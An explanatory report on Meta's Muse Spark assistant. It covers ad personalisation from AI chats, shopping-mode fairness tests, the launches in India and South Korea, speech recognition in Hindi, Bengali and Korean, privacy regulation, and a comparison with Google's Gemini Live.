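Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, that users can't opt out. They also reported that the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea were exempt at first. Meta had written that it hoped to extend the change everywhere "soon", but all three were still exempt when Zoltan checked in December 2026. Elsewhere, people can use their settings to adjust the ads they see. They can also keep WhatsApp out of Accounts Center,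 which links a person's Meta accounts, so that Meta doesn't use their WhatsApp conversations with the assistant to personalise their other accounts.

The policy also affects people who have not used the assistant. Under the revised Facebook privacy policy, Meta collects what others tell its AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. One of Meta's own examples in April was asking what to buy for someone you know. A useful answer might require that person's age, tastes and clothing size, which they did not choose to share.

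Businesses already told Meta about people's activity on their websites, including purchases, so it could target ads. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced that Meta would also be able to use this information to personalise AI responses, starting in July 2026 in the United States and a number of other countries. The assistant could therefore suggest lamps to someone who has just bought a desk online, although Meta's own example was a tent buyer who sees more Reels about camping.

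People can use a setting called "Activity from other businesses" to stop Meta from using their purchases to personalise what they see. At the same time, Meta withdrew an older setting that let them disconnect this activity from their account altogether.

Meta promises not to share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its ad systems. Asking Muse for a desk should therefore not affect the ads someone sees, though asking Meta AI for one can. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, called the promise a policy rather than a property of the system, because Meta could still read the data. Meta planned an encrypted version that would prevent it from doing so.

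### Testing whether the ranking is fair

No outside experiment appears to have measured how shopping mode orders its results. Three effects would be worth testing, each with a different comparison.

A language model may favour an item in a list because of its position. Researchers could test this by having the model choose from ten equally good desks, shuffled before every trial. Without this bias, it should choose the desk in each position about 100 times in 1,000 trials, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If it chose the first desk 160 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The bias would matter in shopping mode if the model always received the web results before the Marketplace listings, or the other way round.

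Researchers could measure the effect of sponsorship by showing the same desk with and without a paid label, or by telling the assistant to promote it in only some conversations, and then comparing how often people chose it. To find out whether people notice the persuasion, researchers would need to ask them afterwards, including those whose assistant had promoted nothing. Otherwise, they couldn't tell people who noticed the persuasion from those who always answer "yes" out of suspicion.

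Meta could run all these tests more easily than anyone else, because it controls the order of the results and sees what people choose. Outsiders can repeat the same request from different accounts and compare the answers, but Marketplace listings change constantly and Meta personalises responses, so two people may see different desks for those reasons alone.

*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Vogue Business survey that offers some evidence about trust in AI shopping, though not about shopping mode itself. In the survey, 24% of respondents trusted product recommendations and summaries from AI chatbots. Only 31% would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste and knew what they had bought before. More than half had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, so many were predicting how they would feel about something they hadn't tried.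 People may also be more comfortable using AI to shop for a desk than for clothes.

Their behaviour suggests otherwise. Visits to shopping websites from AI assistants rose by 693% over the 2025 holiday season, according to Reuters figures in the same article. The percentage doesn't show how many visits there were, and a large percentage rise is easier from a small starting number. The survey results and the rise in visits are compatible if people like using AI to look for things but want to make the purchase themselves, which is roughly what shopping mode offers. Meta may find it harder to persuade them to use the map, because 40% of those surveyed would not give an AI their location, and without it the assistant can't find a desk within ten miles.

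## The launch in India: voice first, with Hindi and Bengali

People in India could use Voice Conversations in the week of Meta's announcement. The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark AI Assistant With Multilingual Voice Interaction Features* reported that the feature was available there only in the standalone Meta AI app, and that the other features Meta had announced, the Live AI camera feature and the shopping tools, were due later in 2026. The Mainstream reported the same limits and attributed the later timing to Meta. Muse Spark also replaced the older Llama model in the Indian app and on the website, with WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger to follow.

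Other coverage implied that everything had arrived at once. Lakshmi's *Meta AI is rolling out Muse Spark across its apps* described the camera and shopping features as already available to Indian readers. The reports of a restricted launch are more likely to be right, because a writer could easily get the longer list by paraphrasing Meta's global post but would have no reason to invent a restriction. The two reports that mention the restriction also describe the global features first, as if they were live, so a reader who stopped halfway would get the wrong idea.

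Meta did not mention India in its 12 May post. The two restricted accounts cover the same points in nearly the same order, including live cricket scores, which the global post does not mention, so both publications probably worked from a statement Meta gave to the Indian press.

### What had arrived by December

There appears to be no report of Live AI or shopping mode reaching Indian phones by early December 2026. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, listed more than a dozen stories about Meta AI between 14 August and 11 November, and none announced either feature. The list includes stories as minor as a watch-face shortcut and a contacts tab in WhatsApp, so NDTV would probably have covered a camera assistant for Indian phones. A quiet release to a small group of users could still have gone unnoticed.

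The Muse agent app had not reached India by early October either. On 8 October, Kapoor (2026) reported in *Meta Muse not available in India* that some Indian users had begun to see Muse in Instagram's share section. When they tapped "Get app", they saw a message saying that the service was not available in their country. An icon is therefore poor evidence that Meta has launched a feature in India.

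Some Indians may have been able to talk to the Meta AI app in English before May 2026. When the app launched in April 2025, Indian users could only type to it, according to India TV (2025). An undated Meta page lists voice conversations only in English, in five countries other than India. But in October 2025, Meta (2025) told Indian customers that they could speak to the assistant on their glasses "as well as the Meta AI app", and promised an Indian English voice based on the actor Deepika Padukone as the feature became available. For anyone who already had English voice, the May release brought a new model and probably new languages.

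### How firm the evidence for Hindi and Bengali is

Lakshmi's article is the only detailed report that names the languages. It lists English, Hindi and Bengali, and says users can switch between them during a conversation. The Bridge Chronicle and The Mainstream mention switching between languages but don't name any. Lakshmi's mistakes about the other features make the article a weak source, but the languages do not appear in Meta's global post, so Lakshmi must have got them somewhere else, probably from a statement to the Indian press.

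Hindi would have been a small step for Meta, whose assistant already accepted typed Hindi in both Devanagari and the Latin alphabet. Bengali would have been a larger step, because Meta's undated page does not list it even for typed chats. Hindi support on the phone is therefore very likely and Bengali support is probable, but Meta has not clearly confirmed either in public.

In a statement in Eastern Mirror, Meta claims that Muse Voice Transcribe, the speech recogniser it released in September, natively supports five major Indian languages, but it doesn't name them. Bengali would be among them if Meta chose the five with the most native speakers, which in India's 2011 census were Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. Meta has also not linked this recogniser to Voice Conversations.

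### Why Indian speech is hard to recognise

Many people in Indian cities mix Hindi and English within a sentence, often using English nouns and verbs with Hindi grammar. A speech recogniser therefore has to allow for both languages at every word.

Hindi also distinguishes words by differences in sound that English speakers ignore. *Saat* means seven, while *saath*, pronounced with the tongue curled back for the final consonant and a puff of air after it, means sixty. An assistant that confuses them could set a timer for an hour when someone asks for seven minutes. Latin spelling adds to the confusion, because people also write the word for "with" as *saath*, although it ends in a different consonant.

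Accents carry over into English words. Many Indian speakers pronounce the English *t* with the tongue curled back, and many Bengali speakers pronounce *v* more like *b*, so "vote" sounds close to "boat". A recogniser trained mostly on American English has had few examples of either. Bengali training recordings need variety too, since a system trained largely on speakers from Bangladesh may do less well in Kolkata.

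Many languages have few recordings to train AI on. The Indian constitution recognises 22 languages. The Bangalore company Sarvam AI used data from 10 to develop the software for spoken customer service that it introduced in August 2024, according to The Star's *Cheap AI voice bots are suddenly everywhere in India* (2024).

Names cause mistakes even when the recogniser gets the sounds right. *Asha* is a woman's name and also the Hindi word for hope. Saurabh and Sourav are Hindi and Bengali forms of the same name, and a phone may store either spelling. If the user says "Message Sourav" and the recogniser writes the name in Devanagari, the app has to match it to a contact saved in Latin letters. Muse Voice Transcribe accepts a list of likely names, which helps with this.

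### A cricket question in two languages

Suppose a user asks:

*Kal ka match kitne baje start hoga?*

The sentence means "What time will tomorrow's match start?" "Match" and "start" are English, and the other five words are Hindi. *Kal* can mean either tomorrow or yesterday, as it can in Bengali. The last word, *hoga* ("will be"), shows that it means tomorrow here. If the speaker had said *hua* ("happened") instead, the question would have been about yesterday.

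A chained assistant, with a separate recogniser, language model and synthesiser, has its first difficulty at the first word, because *kal* sounds a little like the English "call". A recogniser weighs how well each word fits the sound against how likely that word is in context:

P(word | sound, context) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | context)

The numbers below are invented. They assume that *kal* fits the sound somewhat better than "call" does.

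| Language the recogniser expects | Score for *kal* | Score for "call" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| Hindi | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 |

With English as the expected language, the recogniser favours "call" over *kal* by about 33 to 1, even though "call" matches the sound less well; with Hindi, it favours *kal* by more than 7 to 1. If it can wait a fraction of a second before choosing, it will also detect *ka*, a very common Hindi word, and can then choose *kal* with more confidence. If it chooses too early, the assistant may start searching for a contact to call.

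The last word is riskier because context doesn't help. "What time will it start?" and "What time did it start?" both make sense for cricket, so the recogniser has to rely almost entirely on the sound. Traffic noise over the *g* in *hoga* could be enough to make it transcribe the word as *hua*.

Say that yesterday's match began at 3.30 pm and tomorrow's begins at 7.30 pm.

| Stage | Correct transcript | Transcript with one wrong word |
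|---|---|---|
| Last word | *hoga* | *hua* |
| Meaning of *kal* | Tomorrow | Yesterday |
| What the assistant looks up | The fixture list | The result |
| Time in the reply | 7.30 pm | 3.30 pm |

In the second case, the language model has correctly answered a question that the user didn't ask, and a better model would give the same answer unless it had some other clue. The fixture list might provide one. If there was no match yesterday, the model could infer that the user meant tomorrow.

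The wording of the reply also affects whether the user can catch a mistake. A user who hears only "half past three" can't, and may arrive four hours early. The fuller reply "Yesterday's match started at half past three" makes the mistake obvious, so the user can ask again.

The synthesiser then has to read a mixed sentence aloud. The natural Hindi for 7.30 is *saadhe saat*, roughly "seven and a half", but many speakers would also accept the English "seven thirty". Either would be easier to follow than Hindi words in Latin letters read with English pronunciation.

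A speech-to-speech model, which has no separate transcript, could make the same mistake about *hoga* because the noise would also affect the audio it receives.

### What a word error rate would and wouldn't show

Meta does not appear to have published a word error rate for Voice Conversations in Hindi or Bengali. Its statement about Muse Voice Transcribe gives no result for any Indian language, so the model's 3.1% error rate on Artificial Analysis's test is weak evidence of its accuracy in Hindi.

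Even a published word error rate would need careful interpretation, because a transcript with more counted errors can be more useful. The cricket question has seven words, so the transcript with *hua* has an error rate of one in seven, or 14%. Another transcript might have every word right but have "match" and "start" in Devanagari where the reference transcript has them in Latin letters. A simple scoring program would count two wrong words, a rate of 29%, even though this transcript leads to the right answer and the one with *hua* doesn't.

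Researchers can reduce this problem by converting both transcripts to one script before scoring or by accepting several spellings of the same word. Two products may have different error rates in Hindi only because testers scored them differently, so a fair comparison has to use the same recordings and spelling rules.

Bengali further complicates scoring because it attaches some endings directly to nouns, including borrowed English ones. For example, "of the match" is a single word, *matcher*. If a recogniser outputs *match er* with a space, simple scoring counts one wrong word and one added word, although the sounds are right. Character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, counts only the extra space as an error. So a higher word error rate in Bengali than in Hindi would not prove that the recogniser recognises Bengali speech less accurately.

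The most useful test of an assistant would measure how often it answers spoken questions correctly. Researchers could record speakers in Delhi, Kolkata and smaller towns asking the same questions, with and without English mixed in, and also type those questions in. The difference between the typed and spoken results would show how much accuracy users lose because of the speech system.

### Hindi and Bengali on the glasses

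In October 2025, seven months before the May launch on phones, Meta added Hindi support to Ray-Ban Meta glasses in India. Owners could select Hindi in the settings and use it to ask questions, take photos and videos, answer calls and texts, and control music. Meta said the update used tools from Sarvam.

It is unclear how much of the system Sarvam supplied. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sarvam Partners with Meta to Bring Indic Voices to AI Glasses* credits Sarvam's language models and quotes the company as "starting with full Hindi support", which suggests that Sarvam expected to add other languages. Meta has not said whether the phone's Hindi voice also uses Sarvam's technology.

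Bengali has a lower level of support on the glasses. Meta lists it among 18 "additional languages" that it offers through unnamed partners. The list includes three other languages spoken in India, Gujarati, Malayalam and Punjabi. These languages work only when the glasses are connected to Wi-Fi, so a Bengali speaker on a Kolkata street would need something like a phone hotspot. Calling, messaging and sharing may not work. The assistant may take longer to answer questions about what the wearer is looking at, and the wearer may be unable to choose its voice.

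Live AI may also be unavailable in the additional languages, but this doesn't affect users in India while Meta limits Live AI on the glasses to North America.

| Device | Hindi | Bengali | How the user changes language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, Voice Conversations | Reported in May 2026 | Reported in May 2026 | By speaking, mid-conversation |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Full support since October 2025 | Through a partner, with limits | In the settings |

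The last column matters most to someone who mixes languages. Meta promises that users can change language while talking on the phone, but on the glasses they choose a preferred language in advance. The glasses may still understand "match" and "start" in a Hindi sentence, since both words are common in everyday Hindi, but Meta has not promised that the glasses can follow a full switch to English and back.

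Hindi is missing from the list of additional languages, which fits Meta's description of it as fully supported. Telugu and Kannada are also missing. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta added both in version 21 of the glasses' software, starting with its early-access programme.

Meta has also tried India-specific uses for the glasses. Wearers can say "Hey Meta, follow" and the name of a cricket team to hear scores and wickets as they happen. In October 2025 Meta was testing payments of less than 1,000 rupees. The wearer looks at a shop's QR code and says "Hey Meta, scan and pay", and the money comes from a bank account linked to WhatsApp. Since the code identifies the shop, the glasses don't have to recognise its name from speech.

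### India's place in Meta's plans

India was already the largest market for Meta AI in 2024, within months of the assistant's June launch there, according to Meta's finance chief, Susan Li. BOOM's *Meta AI Sees India As Largest Market, Reveals CFO Susan Li* noted that she gave no number of users, and that WhatsApp had about 500 million users in India.

Li saw particularly promising signs of repeat use on WhatsApp. But in May 2026 Meta put its new voice feature in the standalone app, which people have to install, and Muse Spark was not yet available on WhatsApp in India. So the launch probably reached only a small part of Meta's Indian audience at first.

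In 2024, well before Meta's launch, Google announced its rival voice assistant, Gemini Live, in nine Indian languages, including Hindi and Bengali. According to Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products*, more than 40% of the people using Gemini in Indian languages already relied on voice. This is a strong reason to launch voice before the other features, although the figure covers only people who had chosen an Indian language.

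If Lakshmi's list is complete, Meta launched more than a year after Google, with two Indian languages compared with Google's nine. According to Google's *Supercharging Search for India*, the company has since added spoken conversation to its search engine in India with Search Live, and extended AI Mode, the AI version of its search, from English and Hindi to seven more Indian languages. In May 2026, a Marathi or Tamil speaker who wanted to talk to an assistant in their own language had a clear reason to choose Google's.

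## The launch in South Korea: a new market for Meta AI

*"Finally landing in Korea"... Meta AI joins the AI chatbot battle* (Joo, 2026) reported on 14 May 2026 that people in South Korea could now use the Meta AI app and website, both running on Muse Spark. The assistant was new to South Korea, whereas in India Meta changed the model behind an assistant that people had been using since 2024 and added a voice feature to its app.

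Joo lists image analysis, search, content generation and simple web-based creations among the functions. Users could switch between Instant mode and a slower "Reasoning mode", and several agents could work on one question at the same time. Joo's examples, an airport snack stand and a family trip to Florida, come from Meta's global announcement in April. A family in Seoul is unlikely to holiday in Florida, so the article probably relies on Meta's material rather than a trial of the app.

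### Whether Koreans got voice and the live camera

Joo mentions neither Voice Conversations nor Live AI. Meta had announced both at 11 pm on 12 May, Seoul time, 31 hours before Joo's article appeared, so Korean reporters had time to include them. In India, voice was the main news that week. If the app had supported voice conversations in Korean at launch, Meta would have had good reason to advertise them. Voice Conversations was therefore probably not part of the Korean launch, although the app might have included an English version that Meta did not publicize.

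In April, Meta AI could already answer the question in the snack example from a single photo. The example is easy to mistake for Live AI because the user opens the app and points the phone's camera at the stand.

There appears to be no report of either feature reaching Korean phones later in 2026. The app did get a newer model in July, when Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available through Thinking mode in the app and on the website, according to the ZDNet Korea article *메타, 코딩AI '뮤즈 스파크 1.1' 공개…오픈AI·앤트로픽 추격* (남, 2026). Instant mode may still have used the older version.

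### A delay that Meta has not explained

Korean reports put the delay at about a year, counting from the release of the standalone app in April 2025. Meta had already shown a test version of the assistant in September 2023 and opened the assistant in English in about ten countries in April 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Instagram and Facebook Also Use AI Chatbots* noted at the time that Meta had given no date for South Korea. Koreans waited just over two years after the April 2024 release.

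Meta AI launched in Taiwan in November 2025, six months before it launched in South Korea. The Taiwan launch covered the web, Messenger and Instagram, according to *Meta AI is now officially live in Taiwan* (Rocky, 2025). In South Korea, Meta AI was at first available only in the app and on the website.

Meta does not appear to have explained the delay or the narrower start. At the launch, it said it was working to make its AI reflect Korean culture, language and context, but did not say this work had delayed the release.

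### A market where most people already used ChatGPT

ChatGPT had 22.93 million monthly users in South Korea in February 2026, according to figures from the research firm WiseApp Retail cited in *"Now It's Time to Monetize AI"... Big Tech Flocks to South Korea* (Jo, 2026). They spent 50.47 million hours on it that month, or about 2.2 hours each. The same firm estimated that roughly half of the country's 51 million people used a generative AI app that month, according to *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (The Express Tribune, 2026), so about nine in ten generative AI app users used ChatGPT.

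Microsoft's AI Economy Institute gives a lower figure, with 37.1% of South Koreans using generative AI in the first quarter. That share of the whole population would be about 19 million people, fewer than WiseApp counts for ChatGPT alone, so the two organisations must be measuring different things. Microsoft's figure is more useful for the trend. Usage rose by 6.4 percentage points in one quarter, the largest increase of any country in the survey.

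Anthropic's Claude grew quickly in South Korea, so many Koreans were evidently willing to try another assistant. They installed it 506,684 times in April, nearly 12 times as often as in January. It reached 1.01 million monthly users, which put it third in the ranking by Mobile Index, another app-tracking service. Claude accounted for 17.7% of chatbot installs that month and ChatGPT for 32.2%, which implies a total of about 2.9 million.

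It is less clear that South Korean users would choose Meta AI. Jo attributes Claude's growth to developers and professionals, while Meta had acknowledged gaps in Muse Spark's coding ability. In a survey by the research company PMI, 44.4% of Korean generative AI users said they used the technology frequently or actively for work. Grok is a closer comparison for Meta AI because it also belongs to a social network. Grok's worldwide downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, and its growth in South Korea had slowed.

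Jo gives no user numbers for Gemini or for the AI features of Korea's two big internet companies, Naver and Kakao. Naver uses its own model, HyperCLOVA X, for search summaries and shopping recommendations. Kakao adds ChatGPT-based features to KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. People may use these features without thinking of them as chatbots, so a count of chatbot apps would understate the competition.

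In South Korea, KakaoTalk also takes away one of Meta's usual advantages, the reach of WhatsApp. Meta's global plan for Muse Spark began with WhatsApp, which gives the assistant an enormous audience in India. Joo listed Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the glasses as the places where Meta was expected to add the assistant in South Korea, but did not list WhatsApp. Meta would have to persuade Koreans to open its AI while browsing Instagram, since many of their private conversations take place in KakaoTalk, which already has OpenAI's technology.

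Meta AI is free, but that may not set it apart for long. On 13 July the science ministry announced "AI for All", a plan to choose two or three companies to build a free general-purpose chatbot that every citizen could use without limits. MLex's *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026) reported that the full service was due by the end of the year. The government wants to reduce the country's reliance on foreign platforms and to offer public services that those platforms lack.

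ChatGPT's free version, meanwhile, became a little less attractive. On 19 June, OpenAI began testing ads in South Korea for adults on its free plan and its 13,000-won-a-month Go plan, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT Advertising Service' in Korea for Free and Go Plans* (2026). Meta AI's chats had no ads in December. There appears to be no public figure for how many Koreans have used Meta AI since it opened, so it is impossible to say whether ChatGPT's ads have helped it.

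### What good Korean would require

No published test seems to have measured Muse Spark's Korean, typed or spoken. Jo writes that foreign models are improving quickly in Korean and that local companies are losing their language advantage, but this is a judgement about the industry, not a test of Meta's model.

Speech would be a harder test than text because a statement and a question in casual Korean can use the same words and differ only in intonation. *Geu sikdang mun dadasseo* means "That restaurant has closed" with a falling voice and "Has that restaurant closed?" with a rising one. If a speech recogniser leaves out the question mark, the language model may suggest somewhere else to eat when the user wanted it to check the opening hours. A recogniser that uses intonation to add punctuation could avoid this mistake.

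Spoken replies in Korean are also difficult to get right. For example, Korean has two sets of numbers, and people use both to tell the time. They say 7.30 as *ilgop si samsip bun*, using a native Korean number for the hour and one of Chinese origin for the minutes. A synthesiser that used the same set for both would be understandable but sound wrong to Koreans.

The right level of politeness in Korean depends on context that the assistant may not have. "Thank you" is *gomawo* to a close friend and *gamsahamnida* to an employer. To write "thanks for yesterday", the assistant has to know who will read it or ask the user.

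Spacing distorts word error rates in Korean, as it does in Bengali. *Hal su isseoyo* ("I can do it") is three words in standard spelling, but people often write it without spaces. If a recogniser did the same, a simple scoring program would give the transcript an error rate of 100%, even with every sound right.

### The glasses, and products that did not arrive

Meta (2026) announced that its Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses would go on sale in South Korea on 25 May, less than two weeks after the app. Prices would start at 690,000 won, or about $460 at 1,500 won to the dollar. Meta suggested asking the built-in assistant about a historic site in Busan or for cooking tips based on the ingredients in a kitchen.

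The announcement did not say that wearers could ask questions in Korean, and support for the language seems to have come later. On 22 July, when the three national mobile carriers began selling the Ray-Ban model, Yun (2026) reported in *Three Major Telecom Companies Simultaneously Launch 'Ray-Ban Meta'* that Meta AI had added Korean. The earliest buyers may have had to speak to their glasses in English or another supported language. According to Stripes Korea, wearers can now use Korean to ask questions, take photos, control music and send messages. One of the carriers, SK Telecom, has its own personal assistant, A., so it is selling a competitor's product.

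A reporter from the Asia Business Daily tried the glasses at an event in Meta's Seoul office on 4 June. The reporter told the assistant to take a photo, and it took one as the light on the frame flashed. The reporter praised the convenience of an assistant that works from the wearer's point of view, but did not describe asking it about anything in view. The article covers the camera, speakers and controls more than Muse Spark.

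| Product or feature | Status in South Korea |
|---|---|
| Meta AI app and website | Open by 14 May 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta | On sale since 25 May |
| Korean on the glasses | Reported on 22 July |
| Voice Conversations on the phone | No report of a launch |
| Live AI on the phone | No report of a launch |
| Live AI on the glasses | Not offered; North America only |
| Meta AI in Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Expected in May, with no date; no report of a launch |
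| Muse agent app | Not released as of early October |

On 5 October, 차 (2026), in *"한국에 출시도 안 했는데 난리" 한달 만에 주가 30% 폭등…'우회접속'까지 등장*, reported that ways to sign up for Muse from South Korea were spreading even though Meta had not released the app there. Later that month, Meta chose Japan as Muse's first market outside North America, according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*, which says users can give it instructions by text or voice.

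### Korean rules on AI and personal data

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, 16 weeks before Joo's report. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a service uses it and label what it produces. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, advises American companies to prepare notices in Korean and to check before launch whether their product counts as generative, high-impact or large-scale advanced AI. Meta AI is clearly generative, since it writes text and makes images. Whether it counts as large-scale depends on how much computation went into training the model, which outsiders can't easily estimate for Muse Spark because Meta has not disclosed the model's size.

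Voice makes the notice slightly harder to deliver. Someone talking to a phone in their pocket won't see a label on the screen, so a message at sign-up or a spoken one at the start of the conversation would work better. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is small for a company like Meta, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Privacy law has cost Meta far more. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, fined it 30.8 billion won in September 2022 for using people's activity on other websites and apps to personalise ads without proper consent. In November 2024 the commission fined Meta another 21.6 billion won after finding that it had collected sensitive information, including religion and political views, from about 980,000 Korean Facebook users and let advertisers use it.

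Both cases concerned advertising, which is also where Meta's treatment of Korean users differs most clearly. Meta uses AI conversations to choose ads, but South Korea is exempt. Meta has not linked the exemption to the fines.

The glasses raised a newer worry about secret filming. By July they were spreading quickly in South Korea, and their close resemblance to ordinary glasses had people worried, according to Edaily's *AI 글래스 보급 급증 속…'불법촬영' 등 사생활침해 우려도 가중* (2026). In late August, Kim wrote in *Lack of regulations on smart glasses* (2026) that data protection was not keeping up with sales.

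The commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said on 7 December that it would publish guidelines on smart glasses that month. According to *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"* (안, 2026), she considers it important for the glasses to have a sound, light or other signal that people nearby can recognise. In its Korean announcement, Meta promised a light for photos and videos. But on the current models the light stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, and Meta has rejected a warning sound loud enough for bystanders to hear. If the guidelines follow Song's remarks and cover AI questions as well as saved pictures, Meta's present design would not meet them.

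Song also said that once a recording reaches a server or the company behind the service, that company has the full duties of a data controller. It must protect the recording, including when sending it abroad. The same duties should apply to a picture from the Meta AI app on a phone, because the app also sends the picture to Meta for an answer.

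## Google's Gemini Live as the comparison

Gemini Live is the spoken mode of Google's Gemini app. By May 2026, people could interrupt it, ask about what their phone's camera showed, or share their screen with it. It and ChatGPT's voice mode were the closest products to what Meta announced that month.

### Who compared the two

Nobody appears to have tested Gemini Live against Meta's new features in the week of the announcement. The closest comparison is Android Central's comment that Meta seemed "somewhat inspired" by Google. The writer was referring to Muse Spark's focus on everyday tasks and did not name Gemini Live, and the article relies on Meta's feature list. Hall worked from the same list, mentioned Gemini only as a competitor in the App Store, and compared the Threads chatbot with Grok. Android Authority's *Muse Spark is Meta’s answer to Gemini*, published in April, compares the two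 companies' models in its headline but covers Meta's AI strategy, not voice.

A side-by-side test exists, but it is too old to settle the question. For Tom's Guide's *I almost ignored this voice assistant*, a reviewer spoke the same five requests to Meta AI and Gemini Live on an iPhone and preferred Meta AI on four. Meta had then recently launched its standalone app, so the test probably dates from mid-2025, about a year before Muse Spark took over the voice feature.

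The reviewer liked that Meta AI offered several dinner ideas at once, while Gemini Live suggested one and asked whether there was any pasta in the house. Someone cooking with a phone on the counter might well prefer Gemini Live's approach. Meta AI kept interrupting with "Happy to help!" while the reviewer was asking for summer reading, but it won that round because its suggestions were better. Gemini Live won on jokes. There was only one judge, who tried each request once, so a second run could easily have gone differently.

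### Gemini Live from 2024 to December 2026

Google introduced Gemini Live in 2024 for free-flowing conversation and left complex typed questions to the ordinary Gemini app, according to *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026). Users could already interrupt Gemini Live that year.

The camera and screen sharing followed in March 2025. Business Today (2025) reported that a Reddit user with a Xiaomi phone gave the first public demonstration of screen sharing. Smartprix's *Gemini Live Camera Input And Screen Sharing* reported that Google began offering both features free to Pixel 9 and Galaxy S25 owners on 7 April. One of Google's examples, quoted in heise's *Google Gemini Live*, was pointing the camera at a blocked drain and asking what was wrong. Meta made much the same suggestion a year later, that users ask Live AI about something around the house.

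By February 2026, Gemini Live could show maps, weather cards and photos during a conversation, according to Google. Users could also point the camera at a room and ask for an image of it redesigned.

Google then changed the underlying model four times in just over eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Main change for users |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Faster replies; keeps track of a conversation for twice as long |
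| 26 August | Gemini 3.5 Live | Better with interruptions, live pictures and mixed languages |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | More reasoning |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live | Much shorter wait for a reply |

The March description comes from 9to5Google, the August description from TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade*, and the September date from Li's *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (2026). These sources describe Google's claims about its own models. TechRadar also wrote that Gemini Live could not use other tools before August, which can't be quite right, because Google was already advertising help with email and flights in February.

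In August, Gemini Live users gained the ability to hand over larger jobs. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) describes a link to Gemini Spark, an agent that can work for days or weeks on something like a weekly meal plan and is unrelated to Meta's Muse Spark. Users could also sort their Gmail by voice, hear a summary of the day ahead and ask about earlier chats. Gemini Spark requires a Google AI Pro subscription, and the daily summary requires at least the cheaper AI Plus.

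Gemini 4 Live cut the wait for the first sound to 0.39 seconds, according to Google figures reported in McNeal's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (2026). Google says this is more than three times faster than Gemini 3.8 Live, which implies that the older model took at least 1.17 seconds. The update also added voices with Indian, South Korean and other accents, and extended Gemini Live to Samsung's smart glasses. Developers pay the same rates as before, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026).

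According to a summary of Google's model card in TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, the model, despite its name, builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, the basis of the March version, and takes some abilities from the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### What Google tells developers about sound and video

Google sells the models behind Gemini Live to other companies, so it has to document what they accept and produce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists sound, images, video and text as inputs, and sound and text as outputs. The model can therefore speak without a separate speech synthesiser, which Muse Spark probably needs.

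The limit on input is 131,072 tokens, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, about half of what the April version of Muse Spark could take. At the rates Google published for earlier Gemini models, one camera frame and one second of sound together use 290 tokens. A conversation with the camera on would reach the limit in about seven and a half minutes:

131,072 ÷ (258 + 32) ≈ 452 seconds

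A session would last about 22 minutes with low-resolution frames and about 68 minutes with sound alone. The newer model may count tokens differently, and an app can extend a session by discarding old frames.

The same page says that the model can't generate images or use Google Maps directly, although people can get both images and maps in Gemini Live. The model supports function calling, so it probably requests the map or image from another service, as Meta's assistant may also do.

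Google also gives a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model has no training data. The March model's cutoff was January 2025, and TrustList lists the same date for Gemini 4 Live, released almost two years later. Both models therefore need a web search to answer a question about last night's match.

Meta has published no comparable document for Voice Conversations or Live AI. Google's documents describe the model that developers use, but Google may run it with different settings in its own app.

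### Feature by feature, in May and December 2026

The table covers the Meta AI app, not Muse. "Unknown" means that neither company's public material, nor reporting on it, gives a clear answer.

| | Gemini Live, May | Meta AI, May | Gemini Live, December | Meta AI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an off switch | Yes |
| Languages | English and at least nine Indian languages; full list unknown | English; Hindi and Bengali reported; full list unknown | Better at mixed languages; full list unknown | Unknown whether Meta added any |
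| Phone camera | Yes | Announced, no date | Yes | Unknown where it is available |
| Screen sharing | Yes | None announced | Yes | None announced |
| Visual pointers | Announced in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Connected services | Email, flights, maps and others | Reels, maps, image generation | Gmail, Calendar, Home, YouTube, Spotify and many others | Unknown whether Meta added any |
| Devices | Android phones, iPhones | Phones; Live AI also on Meta's glasses | Android phones, iPhones, Samsung's glasses | Phones; Live AI also on Meta's glasses |
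| Countries | India and others; full list unknown | India, very probably the US; full list unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Price | Free | Free | Free, with some paid extras | Free |

Two numbers in Google's publicity don't belong in the table because they describe products other than Gemini Live. The "more than 70 languages" in the December announcement are for Live Translate, a separate translation model, and the "over 200 countries" in March are for Search Live, the spoken version of Google's search engine.

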